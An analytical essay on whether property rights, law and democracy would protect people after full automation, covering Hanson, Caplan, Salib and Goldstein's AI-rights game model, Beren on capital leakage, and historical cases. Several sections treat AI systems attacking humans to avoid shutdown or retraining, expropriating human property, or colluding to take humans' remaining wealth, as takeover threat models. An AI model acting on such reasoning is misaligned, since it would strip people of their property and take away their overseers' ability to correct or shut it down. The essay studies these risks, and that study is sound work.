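The 18 per cent rate is from Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario after wages collapse. If the economy grew tenfold and people received the share that now goes to aid, they would get 2.6 per cent of today's average income, or about $1,600 a year in a country where the average is $60,000. With the share that now goes to pensions, they would get 88 per cent. Their incomes would therefore depend a lot on whether the people who control the income from machines see them more like pensioners or like foreigners who receive aid.

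People who lost their jobs to machines would probably be treated much like pensioners at first. They would be fellow citizens with relatives throughout government and business, and most would have worked for years. But taxpayers are willing to fund pensions partly because they believe pensioners have earned them. After two or three generations without work, nobody could claim to have earned support that way, and the case for paying people would have to rest on need or citizenship alone. Child benefit and free health care already rest mostly on these, although both exist in countries where most adults work and today's children are likely to pay tax later.

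The norm would also need supporters with some power. The abolitionists, Galen's congregation and the Willowbrook parents could all cause trouble for a government that ignored them. In a very rich economy, preventing destitution would cost so little that the people who control the machines would probably do it if they held ordinary moral views. They would be much less likely to preserve other people's share of the wealth or their say in how it is used. If the people in control didn't hold such views, everyone else's disapproval would have little effect unless votes or property rights still gave it some force.

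## Property and law as protection

A retired couple who own enough shares can live on the dividends without being useful to anyone, as long as companies pay and courts enforce their claims. If most people could live like this under full automation, premise 4 would be false, because property would sustain them after their work had lost its value. But most people would first have to own enough to live on, and the law would have to keep protecting owners who contribute nothing.

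### Retirement among robots

Hanson argues for relying on property in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias. He had asked his students what kind of future robots they would want, and most chose weak, short-lived ones without values of their own. Experts at a workshop accepted powerful robots but thought it very important that they have the right values. Hanson thinks both groups missed the point. People choosing a country to retire to look for friends, low prices and little crime, rather than for stupid inhabitants or particular answers to surveys about values.

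Hanson expects that once robots are far more capable than people, people will be like retirees, with few skills to sell and savings to live on. They should then care mainly about whether robots respect property. He thinks people could prosper for a long time if robots rely on the same law to keep the peace among themselves. A robot that helped cancel human shareholdings would weaken the rules that protect its own. The economy would be so rich that even a modest human income should buy a comfortable life.

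However, a legal system can protect one group's property and not another's. Courts already let adults sign contracts that children can't, and the line is easy to draw. Taking people's property would endanger robots only if the robots feared they would be next. Older robots might well fear this, since newer models could soon be as far ahead of them as they were of people. One of Hanson's readers added that the arrangement could work if many robots competed, but not if one robot held all the power.

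In a 2016 exchange on Econlib about Hanson's book on ems, Caplan compared the human owners to shareholders who control a car company without assembling any cars. He doubted that the humans' control would last, because ems would think so fast that they would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humans, the chance per human year would be around 40 per cent, which corresponds to about 100 generations a year (1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39).

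Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope". Ems might hesitate to rob people who used the same courts and banks and were often their friends. But the em era would last only a year or two, and he could say little about what would follow it. Caplan answered that humans would probably be wiped out within the first year. Caplan's own figures don't quite support this. At a 40 per cent yearly risk, expropriation does not become more likely than not until the second year. People can also survive losing their property if others provide for them.

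The calculation also assumes that every generation faces the same risk. If laws become harder to overturn as they age, the risk could fall quickly. At 0.005 per cent a generation, the annual risk would be about half a per cent. Nobody knows either number. But Caplan is right that ordinary standards of legal stability would not be enough. A risk of 0.5 per cent per generation means one failure every 200 generations on average, or about 5,000 years for humans, and no human legal system has protected the same property for nearly that long.

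### Giving AI systems rights of their own

Hanson's robots benefit from the law themselves, but today's AI systems don't, because the law treats them as their makers' property. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this makes violent conflict with humans likely once AI systems are about as capable as people, plan ahead and have goals of their own. They propose letting such systems make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed, as companies can.

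In their model, humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other side. An attack by humans includes shutting down or retraining the AIs, which a company would want to do to any system whose goals differed from its own. The payoffs are:

| | AIs attack | AIs don't attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | Both get 1,000 | Humans get 5,000, AIs get 0 |
| Humans don't attack | Humans get 0, AIs get 5,000 | Both get 3,000 |

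If AIs attack, humans do better by attacking too, since they get 1,000 rather than 0. If AIs don't attack, humans still do better by attacking, since they get 5,000 rather than 3,000. The same is true for AIs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

Humans and AIs can't just agree not to fight, because if one side broke the agreement, there might be no court left to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would work on its own. It would burden humans without benefiting them, so AIs would expect humans to withdraw it.

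Small trades are easier to enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time, and a court could order either party to deliver what it owed. Suppose each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001 by keeping the peace, more than it could have gained from a successful attack.

This count gives a trade in the distant future the same value as a trade today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just raise the number of trades needed, but with heavy discounting no number would be enough. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/*d*, which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06 per cent. With one trade a day, the model therefore works for anyone who discounts the future by less than about 20 per cent a year, but with one trade a year that limit falls to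 0.06 per cent.

Fear could still lead to war. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. The rights make peace possible, but each side must also believe that the other wants it.

Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence that trade makes people less hostile. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade were more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence comes from trade between humans, who usually have something to sell, and it may not apply if humans have little to sell to AIs.

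People who live on dividends would have much less to offer AIs. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade in resources would protect people only until they had traded those resources away, and that human work would have to remain valuable after that. They expect comparative advantage to keep it valuable for a long time. But even a cook who earns 10 cents an hour has a comparative advantage, and AIs would lose very little if they stopped trading with her.

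Renting out land instead of selling it wouldn't solve this problem. An AI that seized the land could keep using it and stop paying rent. By contrast, an AI that killed a useful scientist would lose her future discoveries. In the model, AIs therefore have a better reason to spare workers than owners, and full automation would leave people only as owners. People could make seizure less worthwhile, and Salib and Goldstein mention an automatic system that would destroy valuable resources if AIs took over.

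AI property rights might also speed up the loss of human wealth. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi argues that AIs would have trouble doing business without property, but that if they could own it, the ones that invested best would end up with all the capital. He also thinks AIs might agree to take what humans had left while respecting one another's property. This possibility is the hardest one for Hanson's argument to answer.

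*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) suggests a compromise called an A-corp, a company that AI systems run but identifiable humans must own. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. Its main purpose is to help courts work out which AI caused a particular harm, but it would also leave legal title to AI-run businesses with people.

### A larger fortune and a smaller share

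AIs could come to own most of the world's wealth without taking anything from anyone. Suppose humans start with 90 per cent of all wealth and AIs with 10 per cent, and all wealth earns 10 per cent a year. If AIs reinvest all their earnings and humans spend half of theirs, AI wealth grows by 10 per cent a year and human wealth by 5 per cent.

| Years | Human wealth, compared with the start | All wealth, compared with the start | Human share |
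|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 25 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 74% |
| 47 | 9.9 | 18 | 50% |
| 100 | 132 | 1,500 | 8% |

The human share of wealth falls below half after about 47 years and to about 8 per cent after 100, although human wealth is by then more than 130 times larger. A family with $100,000 could spend $5,000 in the first year and, 100 years later, over $650,000 a year. If people spent a fifth of their returns instead of half, their share of wealth would take about 120 years to fall below half.

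This is only a relative loss, except for things in limited supply, such as the land Duvenaud worries about. If land prices rose as fast as total wealth, human wealth after a century would buy about 9 per cent as much land as it did at the start.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren argues that people's share of capital would shrink even if they owned all of it at the start. In an economic revolution, most growth comes from new kinds of business. Index funds mainly hold established companies, so their investors miss much of this growth. Successful new firms also often need little outside money. Investors can't tell in advance how much a new venture will be worth, so they can't bargain for all the profit. AI agents running such ventures would keep some of the profit and reinvest it.

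Beren calls this leakage. If newcomers take 1 per cent of the original owners' share in each round of growth, the owners lose half of it after 69 rounds. He thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of new value today. If their share halved in every round, they would have an eighth of it left after three rounds, and faster growth would make each round shorter.

Beren also doubts that shareholders would have much control. Managers already know far more about a company than its investors do, especially diversified investors. AI managers would also think faster and work in industries that no human understood. The shareholders in Caplan's car company can at least read a report and replace the board, while shareholders in a company run by AI could probably only replace one AI with another, perhaps relying on a third AI for advice.

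A reader replying to the LessWrong copy of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argued that capital leaks away from human owners only if AIs want things for themselves. If people could build AIs that worked wholeheartedly for their owners and were as competitive as any others, the owners would keep most of the capital. This seems right, so the paper's argument applies much more strongly to AIs with independent goals than to obedient ones. Beren wants governments to prevent the creation of AIs that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without human control, and he sees little commercial reason to build them. He also expects humans to keep political power for longer than economic power, and to live far better than they do now for decades or even centuries.

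### English landowners

Beren draws a historical comparison with the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled the government when industrialisation began. If owning capital were enough to protect their position, aristocrats should have ended up owning the factories, but within one or two centuries they had become a minor force.

He gives no figures, but British data broadly support his account. Farming's share of national income fell from about a third in 1801 to about 6 per cent in 1901. Yet in the 1870s around 7,000 people still owned about four fifths of the land in the United Kingdom, and according to the historian W. D. Rubinstein, landowners made up more than half of the country's richest people until about 1880. So it took more than a century of industrial growth for other fortunes to overtake those of landowners.

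Cheap grain then arrived from North America, and wheat prices fell by more than half between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s. In 1894 Parliament introduced a new estate duty with a top rate of 8 per cent, which reached 40 per cent in 1919 and 80 per cent in 1949, and many families sold their land. Their political power hadn't protected them either. In 1846 a Parliament dominated by landowners had repealed the tariffs on imported grain, partly because some of them thought free trade would be good for the country.

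Some landowners became much richer. The Grosvenor family's fields west of London became Mayfair and Belgravia, and the family is still among the richest in Britain. One of Beren's readers thought such examples undermined his argument, since the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this average counts only families who kept their titles and leaves out those who lost their fortunes, such as the French royal family. Another reader asked for figures on how often each outcome occurred.

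As in the example above, most English landowners stayed comfortable while their share of national wealth shrank. Beren adds that a moderately rich person with a country house today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago.

But landowners' children could become bankers or marry into industrial families, and it's less clear how people could join the new elite if it consisted of machines. Beren hopes people will eventually merge with AI. Elected governments also imposed the taxes that broke up the estates, and they did not want to leave former landowners homeless.

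### Owners who could not defend their property

Other owners lost almost everything. By 1830 the Cherokee in the south-eastern United States had a written constitution, courts, a newspaper and treaties that guaranteed their land. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their territory. Georgia gave the land to its own citizens by lottery anyway. The federal government then signed a treaty in which a small Cherokee faction gave up the land. In 1838 soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokee to move west, and perhaps 4,000 of them died.

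Throughout this time, white Americans relied on property law in dealing with one another, including when they sold the land they had taken. Seizing Cherokee land didn't make their own titles less secure. This is strong evidence against the hope that robots would protect human property merely because they needed property law themselves.

Later losses looked more like ordinary business. From 1887, Congress divided many reservations into private plots for Native American families and sold much of the remaining land to settlers. Many of the families then sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. By 1934, the land held by Native Americans had fallen from about 138 million acres to 48 million.

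Expropriation can continue even when it damages the economy. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which pursued rich merchants of Jewish descent because it could take their assets and use the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant, since they couldn't recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower. As Hanson would expect, persecuting one group made trade less safe for everyone. The Inquisition continued because it gained the assets while other people bore most of the losses.

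Many people keep property they couldn't defend themselves. The police and courts will usually protect an orphan's trust fund, for example. But the Cherokee had a court ruling in their favor that nobody was willing to enforce. Under full automation, the enforcers might be machines, and whoever commanded them would decide whether to enforce humans' property rights.

### People who own little

Even perfectly secure property rights wouldn't help people who own nothing. The World Inequality Lab estimates that the poorer half of the world's adults own about 2 per cent of its wealth, while the richest tenth own about three quarters. Most people now live mainly on wages or on support from someone who earns them.

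In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider what would follow if wages disappeared. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to become more concentrated unless wars, taxes or reckless heirs intervene. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose. They argue that once robots can use the hammers, this correction stops and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

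Their figures for the United States use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and in 2022, 42 per cent owned no shares, even indirectly through a fund. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their homes. A cheap house doesn't help produce robots or computers, so it would probably gain little value from automation.

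If everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, inequality would stop growing. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an essay that predicts this because everyone would have roughly equally good AI investment advisers. Nobody could then rise by working hard or founding a company, so today's ranking of rich and poor would become permanent.

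Trammell and Patel expect the wealth gap to keep widening, because rich people save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to small investors. Private firms held 8 per cent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. Trammell and Patel also share Boix's worry that cheap labour will lose its value, and they expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones. Natural resources wouldn't make up for this soon, since they account for only about 5 per cent of world income.

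Their main remedy is a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. A single country would have trouble collecting it, particularly when growth is fast. If investors earn 5 per cent a year and put all new investment in a country with lower taxes, after about a decade that country holds twice as much of their capital as the higher-tax one. At 100 per cent, this takes one year.

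Critics disagree about whether this is the right problem. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) notes that the argument combines many separate issues, including how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. Zvi reports another economist's view that only inequality in consumption matters, and that taxing capital would discourage investment. Trammell and Patel have since added a note accepting that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would avoid this inefficiency, but they say it would still let capital eventually become completely concentrated.

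Zvi doesn't object to other people owning galaxies if everyone has plenty, although he accepts that great wealth tends to become power. He thinks Trammell and Patel have assumed away the harder problem of why anyone would respect human property on that scale. A very small tax would make everybody rich if voters remained in control, but if they didn't, a tax plan would be of little use and people without capital would depend on charity.

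### Giving everyone capital

A government could give everyone some capital while people still had power over the government. In 1797 Thomas Paine proposed paying £15 to every person at the age of 21 out of a tax on inheritances. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps with a "baby bonus" for every child. A US law passed in 2025 offers $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. If the money grew by 5 per cent a year after inflation, it would be worth about $2,400 when the child turned 18.

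Living on capital takes much more. To receive $20,000 a year, a person needs $400,000 if it earns 5 per cent. Giving that much to each of 340 million Americans would cost $136 trillion, or about 80 per cent of the roughly $170 trillion that US households own. If automation raised returns to 18 per cent, each person would need only $111,000, and the cost would fall to about 22 per cent of today's household wealth. With returns that high, though, people who spent all of them would see their share of a growing economy shrink quickly.

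People who are given capital might not keep it for long. In 1992 the Russian government began giving every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply or put them into funds that collapsed. Within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of Russian industry, partly because of later deals with the government.

A similar mistake would be much worse after full automation, because a family that lost its capital couldn't work to earn it back, and its descendants would inherit nothing. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that the state might have to limit how fast people can spend what they own. It could also forbid them to sell their endowment, just as Alaskans can't sell their claim to future dividends from Alaska's oil fund. A ban on sales would protect people from bad bargains and dishonest buyers, but not from dividend cuts like the one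 Alaska's governor made in 2016.

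## Democracy in a state that no longer needs workers or soldiers

Two years after Alaska's governor halved the oil dividend, Alaskans elected a successor who had promised to restore it. If voters everywhere could protect their share of the income from AI, premise 4 would be false, because elections would keep institutions serving people whose work had lost its value.

A pensioner's vote counts as much as an engineer's, so a country of unemployed people could elect a government that taxed the owners of machines and shared the money. But this requires officials to count the ballots honestly and losing politicians to leave office. Both groups might stop doing so if ordinary people had nothing to bargain with except their votes.

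### Five arguments for democracy

Goldstein and Salib give the fullest defence of relying on voters. In their comparison with Marx, they stress that nobody in his time could have predicted how markets and governments would respond to the problems he saw. For example, the American government broke up Standard Oil when it became too powerful, and new occupations replaced coal mining.

They take the standard arguments for democracy and ask whether advanced AI and other large changes, such as settling space, would undermine each one.

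| Argument | How democracy helps | What Goldstein and Salib expect |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A majority of many voters is more often right than one person | Weaker, because new technology will make individual predictions very accurate |
| Public goods | Leaders who need many supporters provide things everyone can use | No obvious reason for change |
| Commitment | Votes make promises to the poor believable, so the poor don't revolt | Uncertain |
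| Error correction | Voters can remove bad rulers and reverse bad policies | Stronger, because the future is harder to predict and dictators may live much longer |
| Pluralism | People with different values can compromise | More important, because AI systems and enhanced humans may disagree about more |

The argument that majorities tend to choose well goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If each of 101 voters independently has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the better of two policies, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. Pooling their judgments is much less useful if everyone can consult an AI adviser that is right 99 per cent of the time.

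Goldstein and Salib use selectorate theory to explain when rulers provide public goods. In this theory, a leader's policies depend on how many supporters he needs to stay in power. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend in a country of a million people. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can give each $1 million. If he needs 500,000, he can give each only $2,000, so he does better to spend the money on a water system worth $3,000 to each person.

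If the ruler in this example needs half of the million people to vote for him, he will build the water system even if none of them has a job. This dependence on votes is probably the best reason to expect democratic governments to keep serving people after full automation.

### Whether democracy would last

A president who loses an election leaves office partly because officials, judges and soldiers would stop obeying him if he stayed. If he could govern with a thousand engineers and an automated police force, he would need the support of only those thousand people to stay in power, even if the constitution required him to leave.

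The commitment argument has a similar weakness. It is based on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites gave people the vote to prevent revolution. Goldstein and Salib accept that elites would have no special reason to share money if the risk of revolution fell to zero, but give two reasons why it might not. Powerful weapons may become cheap enough for ordinary citizens to threaten the state. AI systems with goals of their own but little wealth may also want redistribution, so rulers might have to satisfy them.

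Neither cheap weapons nor demands for redistribution from poor AI systems would give people much security. A government that fears its citizens' weapons may choose to watch everyone instead of paying them. Bostrom, whose work Goldstein and Salib cite on cheap weapons, has described a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck. Poor AI systems might demand redistribution to themselves and have no interest in helping humans.

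Error correction and pluralism are good reasons to want democracy, but they don't show that it would survive. For example, if a dictator expected to live for a thousand years, elections would be more valuable to everyone else, but he would still have no reason to hold one.

The case for liberal democracy over rule by a well-meaning few depends as much on whether democracy lasts as on how well it works. In an illustrative example from Goldstein and Salib, a small group with good morals could seize power, with a 20 per cent chance of creating a society worth 50 per cent of the best possible one. Liberal institutions would certainly achieve 45 per cent. The expected values are 10 and 45 per cent, so liberalism is much better. But if liberal institutions had only a one in five chance of lasting, and were worth nothing otherwise, their expected value would be 9 per cent, just below the small group's.

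They give some reasons to think democracy would last. Taking away the vote requires either broad consent or a coup, and separate branches of government can resist anyone who tries to take control. They see no obvious path from advanced AI in a liberal democracy to one institution dominating everything, because the groups that now share power would have no reason to agree to it. These arguments are more convincing for a sudden takeover than for a slow one. The governments that weakened democracy in Venezuela and Hungary won elections first, and many of their supporters approved of each step.

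### Protesters with time to spare

Strikes would no longer threaten production, but people could still march and block roads. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud argues that governments can tolerate such protests now because most people have jobs and other responsibilities. If 30 or 40 per cent of people had nothing else to do, he thinks the state would have to restrict protest or collapse. Governments also let people travel without permission partly because workers need to commute, and that reason would disappear.

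Wiblin said it seemed contradictory that people would lose their political power just when they had more time and AI help to use it. Duvenaud replied that governments would crack down precisely because people had that time and help.

The prediction about protest may be wrong. People over 65 already make up about a quarter of adults in the average OECD country, and most of them have plenty of free time, but they haven't made their countries ungovernable. When the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed in 1929 and 1930, sociologists found that most families became resigned. They borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging. But in German cities during the same years, many unemployed young men joined the Nazi and Communist groups that fought in the streets. We can't predict from unemployment alone whether people will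 become resigned or violent.

### Police and soldiers who can refuse

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The government had thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen ready, but local commanders let the marchers pass, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed.

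A commander's refusal doesn't always stop a crackdown. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government imprisoned him and found other commanders, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly more. Even so, a ruler who gives such an order risks that nobody will carry it out. With automated forces, he would have to persuade only the few people who controlled them.

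In the earlier example of an automated country, democracy survived only if overthrowing it would cost the elite more than 18.2. Suppose the cost is 25, mostly because officials and soldiers might refuse to cooperate. If machines replace them and the cost falls to 10, a coup becomes worthwhile for the elite.

Rulers have gained this kind of advantage before. *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness* (Hariri and Wingender, 2024) describes a "coercive imbalance" in developing countries, where rulers often acquired sophisticated weapons while the rest of the country was still at an early stage of development. In Western Europe, by contrast, weapons and society modernised together. Automated police and armies could create a similar imbalance in rich countries, because the state would grow stronger while most people became less important to the economy.

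Von Knebel thinks drones are unlikely to replace all military personnel in the near term, though they will reduce the number that governments need. He expects AI surveillance to make protests and revolts easier to prevent. He also cites a prediction that autonomous weapons will become widely available outside governments within about two decades, which would give rulers a reason to keep fearing revolt.

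A country could keep human police and soldiers as a safeguard, or require several human officers to approve any use of force against its own citizens. But a government could repeal such a rule in an emergency, and the officers might be the main people able to stop the repeal. Voters might not support the rule for long. As von Knebel notes, the public will probably press governments to use machines where this saves soldiers' lives. Parents, for example, would have a reason to prefer a robot army even if a human one made their democracy safer.

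Wealth might not stop a democracy's decline once it had begun. Von Knebel cites a study by Boese and colleagues, which found that economic development makes democracies less likely to start becoming autocratic but doesn't protect those that have already started.

### Whether citizens could withhold taxes

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. Goldstein and Salib reply that this misapplies the theory of rentier states, since Beblawi's definition excludes rent produced at home. The Gulf states also own their oil, so they don't have to tax anyone to profit from it. If citizens owned the AI, the government would depend on their taxes, and they could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production, much as workers can strike.

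AI owners would have less leverage over the government than strikers have over an employer, because a government can take over a data centre but an employer can't take over a striker's skills. If ten million shareholders refused to pay tax on their AI income, the government could collect the tax directly from the companies or seize the shares, and the machines would keep running. Owners would have more leverage if the state couldn't operate the AI without them, for example because it ran on millions of privately owned computers.

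Goldstein and Salib agree that ownership matters and distinguish four possibilities. The government might own a single dominant system, a few companies might compete, many people might own cheap systems that are nearly as good as the best, or AI systems might own themselves. They argue that redistribution would spread ownership, because people who received money could buy AI with it. The state would then depend on many citizens. But voters would have to win redistribution first, so it is more useful for preserving their influence than for regaining it.

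They also argue that concentrated ownership might not be a problem for voters. If one private company owned all the AI, a majority could easily vote to expropriate or regulate it, though this would slow growth somewhat. The outcome for voters would depend on what happened to the company afterwards. If the government kept it, the state would own its main source of revenue, as the Gulf monarchies do. Giving every citizen shares would avoid this, but the government could later take the shares back.

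One argument that such taxation can last is that liberal societies have long taxed their highest earners heavily. They have, but rates have varied a lot. The top US federal income tax rate fell from 91 per cent for most of the 1950s to 37 per cent today, even though workers had votes and useful skills throughout.

Redistribution would also answer part of Kulveit and colleagues' concern about markets. If people received half of national income and spent it, companies would still have a strong reason to make what people wanted, whether the money came from wages or from the state.

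### Competition between states

Even a government that wanted to support its citizens might be unable to afford to if rivals spent less on theirs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states must maintain their own strength because no higher authority will protect them, and that automated labour could become the source of economic competitiveness.

*Anarchy as Architect*, an article by MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe in International Studies Quarterly (2024), models this idea. In the model, new technology makes new kinds of society possible, each with a certain level of welfare and competitiveness. Only states that are competitive enough survive. Technology can therefore make people worse off even if it makes better societies possible.

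The numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose a state survives only if it is at least 90 per cent as competitive as the most competitive kind of state.

| Kind of state | Competitiveness | Welfare | Before advanced AI | After advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming autocracy | 70 | 30 | Fails | Fails |
| Industrial democracy | 100 | 70 | Survives | Fails |
| Automated democracy | 120 | 95 | Not yet possible | Fails |
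| Automated autocracy | 150 | 20 | Not yet possible | Survives |

Advanced AI makes the best society in the table possible, but only the worst one survives. This result depends heavily on how competitive a state must be to survive. If states needed to be only 75 per cent as competitive as the strongest, the threshold would be 112.5, and the automated democracy would survive too.

MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe also give ancient examples. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was more plentiful, so rulers could arm large infantry forces. Power then became less concentrated and inequality fell. However, Assyria, which also had a large army with iron weapons, was a brutal monarchy that deported whole populations.

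There is better evidence that rivalry changes what governments do. *Technological Change and the International System* finds, using two hundred years of data, that countries adopt new technology faster when power is spread among more states. Government policies to promote technology are also related to concern about growing competition. This supports the first step in the argument, but a government that adopts machines quickly need not treat its people badly.

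Competition between states has also been fairly mild since 1945, and conquest has eliminated very few of them. North Korea survives with an economy less than a fiftieth the size of South Korea's, partly because it has nuclear weapons and a powerful neighbour that doesn't want it to collapse. A rich democracy with nuclear weapons might likewise survive while spending more on its people than its rivals do, unless AI made those weapons useless.

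Faster growth would make welfare spending a greater disadvantage against rival countries. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and welfare spending reduces one country's annual growth by a sixth. If its rival grows by 3 per cent a year, the country grows by 2.5 per cent, and after ten years the rival's economy is 5 per cent larger. If the rival grows by 30 per cent a year, the country grows by 25 per cent, and after ten years the rival's economy is 48 per cent larger.

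But fast growth would make a fixed level of support much cheaper relative to output. If the payments cost 20 per cent of output at the start and the economy grew by 25 per cent a year, they would cost about 2 per cent of output ten years later. Competition is therefore a greater danger to people's share of the economy than to their basic income, although a government in a close race might still object to spending the 2 per cent.

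Duvenaud expects every party to promise human oversight of AI and then find that competition won't allow it. He cites nuclear weapons as a precedent, saying that nobody held a referendum on whether to build them. Switzerland came close in 1962, when about two thirds of voters rejected a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons. The vote left Swiss governments free to build them, but they then decided not to.

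### Dividing a basic income

Duvenaud thinks politics could become more hostile even if a government resisted all these pressures and paid everyone a basic income, a regular payment with no requirement to work. Today one person can usually earn more without taking anything from another, but if everyone lived on a fixed fund, each group could gain only at others' expense. People would then have less reason to want their neighbours educated, organised and free to speak. A government that decided who got what would also have to judge which ways of life deserved support.

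He accepts that the fund might not be fixed, since people could campaign together for a larger one. But growth would only partly solve the problem. Suppose ten groups share a fund of 100 equally, and any group can spend 1 on a campaign to take 2 in total from the others. Each group gains by campaigning, but if they all do it, the transfers cancel out and each ends up with 9 instead of 10. If the fund grows to 150, each ends up with 14 instead of 15. Every group is much richer than before but still has the same reason to campaign.

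If one of the ten groups spent 1 to enlarge the fund by 10, it would receive only 1 of the increase and gain nothing overall. The other nine groups would share the remaining 9 without spending anything.

An equal payment for every person would remove much of this conflict, because no group could increase its own payment without increasing everyone's. Many governments already pay the same child benefit to rich and poor families. Equal payments wouldn't be enough for everyone, though, because a person who needs round-the-clock care costs far more to support than a healthy one. People would still have to argue about some of the money.

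### Votes for AI systems

The number of people sharing the money and the votes could also change. If AI systems got the vote, anyone with enough computers could create voters who agreed with them. About 155 million people voted in the 2024 American presidential election. If running an AI voter until election day cost $100, running one for each of those people would cost $15.5 billion, roughly what candidates and outside groups spent on that year's federal elections.

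Goldstein and Salib say that reforms would have to prevent this. Their suggestions are:

- deny votes to AI systems that exist to do what a particular person wants, since that person would in effect vote twice
- limit AI systems' combined share of the vote
- limit how fast they can reproduce
- require new AI systems to vary randomly in their political views, or to hold basic liberal values

They think many of these rules should be in the constitution, where an ordinary majority couldn't change them. Even with a limit, AI systems could have a lot of power if they voted together. With a fifth of all votes, they would decide any two-party election in which neither side won more than 62.5 per cent of the human vote.

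The simplest alternative is to give AI systems no votes. Goldstein and Salib say the right choice depends partly on whether AI systems have wellbeing that matters morally. If they do, treating them fairly could conflict with keeping humans in control of the government.

### Who could repeal the replacements

Several policies could deliberately replace what people now get through their usefulness. Each would depend on someone continuing to support it.

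| Policy | What could end it | What might prevent that |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income from the yearly budget | A vote in parliament, or inflation | Voters who rely on the payments |
| Tax on capital or computing | A vote in parliament, or companies that move abroad | Voters, and agreements between countries |
| Public fund that owns shares in AI companies | A government that spends or takes the money | A constitution, and citizens who see the fund as theirs |
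| Constitutional right to basic needs | A large majority, or judges loyal to the government | Independent courts, and officials who obey them |
| Technology that keeps people useful | Machines that no longer need human help | Nothing, once it is cheaper to do without people |

A basic income of $1,000 a month for 340 million Americans would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. The federal government collected roughly $5 trillion in 2024, about half from individual income tax and another third from payroll taxes. Most of that money depends on wages, so under full automation the government would have to find a new source of revenue just as far more people needed support.

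Inflation can make a basic income lose most of its value even if nobody repeals it. In December 2010 Iran began paying nearly all its citizens 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45, to compensate them for higher fuel prices. The government left the amount unchanged for years while prices rose, and the payment lost more than four fifths of its value within a decade. A law linking the payment to prices would have helped, but only as long as the government obeyed it.

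Taxes on capital or computing, such as the token tax proposed in 2026, could supply the money. Companies could respond by building new data centres in countries with lower taxes. A government could also tax the use of AI by customers within its borders, much like a sales tax, which companies could avoid only by giving up those customers. But a high tax on computing might slow a country's growth, which would be a serious drawback if *Anarchy as Architect* is right about competition.

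A public fund would give citizens an ownership claim instead of a promise of payments from future taxes. If AI companies earned $10 trillion a year in profit and a fund owned a tenth of their shares, it could pay each American about $2,900 a year. To pay everyone $12,000, it would need about two fifths of the shares. Shares would be much cheaper before investors expected such profits, which is a strong reason to start early. The government would also have to decide who voted the shares. If ministers did, the fund could give them control over both the economy and the people who lived on its payments.

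Putting these promises in a constitution makes them harder to break, but not impossible. In Hungary's 2010 election, Viktor Orbán's party won 53 per cent of the vote and more than two thirds of the seats, enough to write a new constitution without any other party's support. A constitution is also of little use if nobody will enforce it, as the Cherokee found after winning in the Supreme Court.

Drago and Laine doubt that new institutions alone would be stable, because the people in charge would still have little reason to care about everyone else. They propose three things:

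- Prevent disasters. Better defences against engineered diseases and cyberattacks would leave governments with less reason to put all AI under central control.
- Spread AI widely. People should have tools that make them more productive, and small businesses should own systems adapted to their local knowledge.
- Strengthen democracy. They recommend campaign finance reform, stronger laws against corruption, and faster courts and parliaments.

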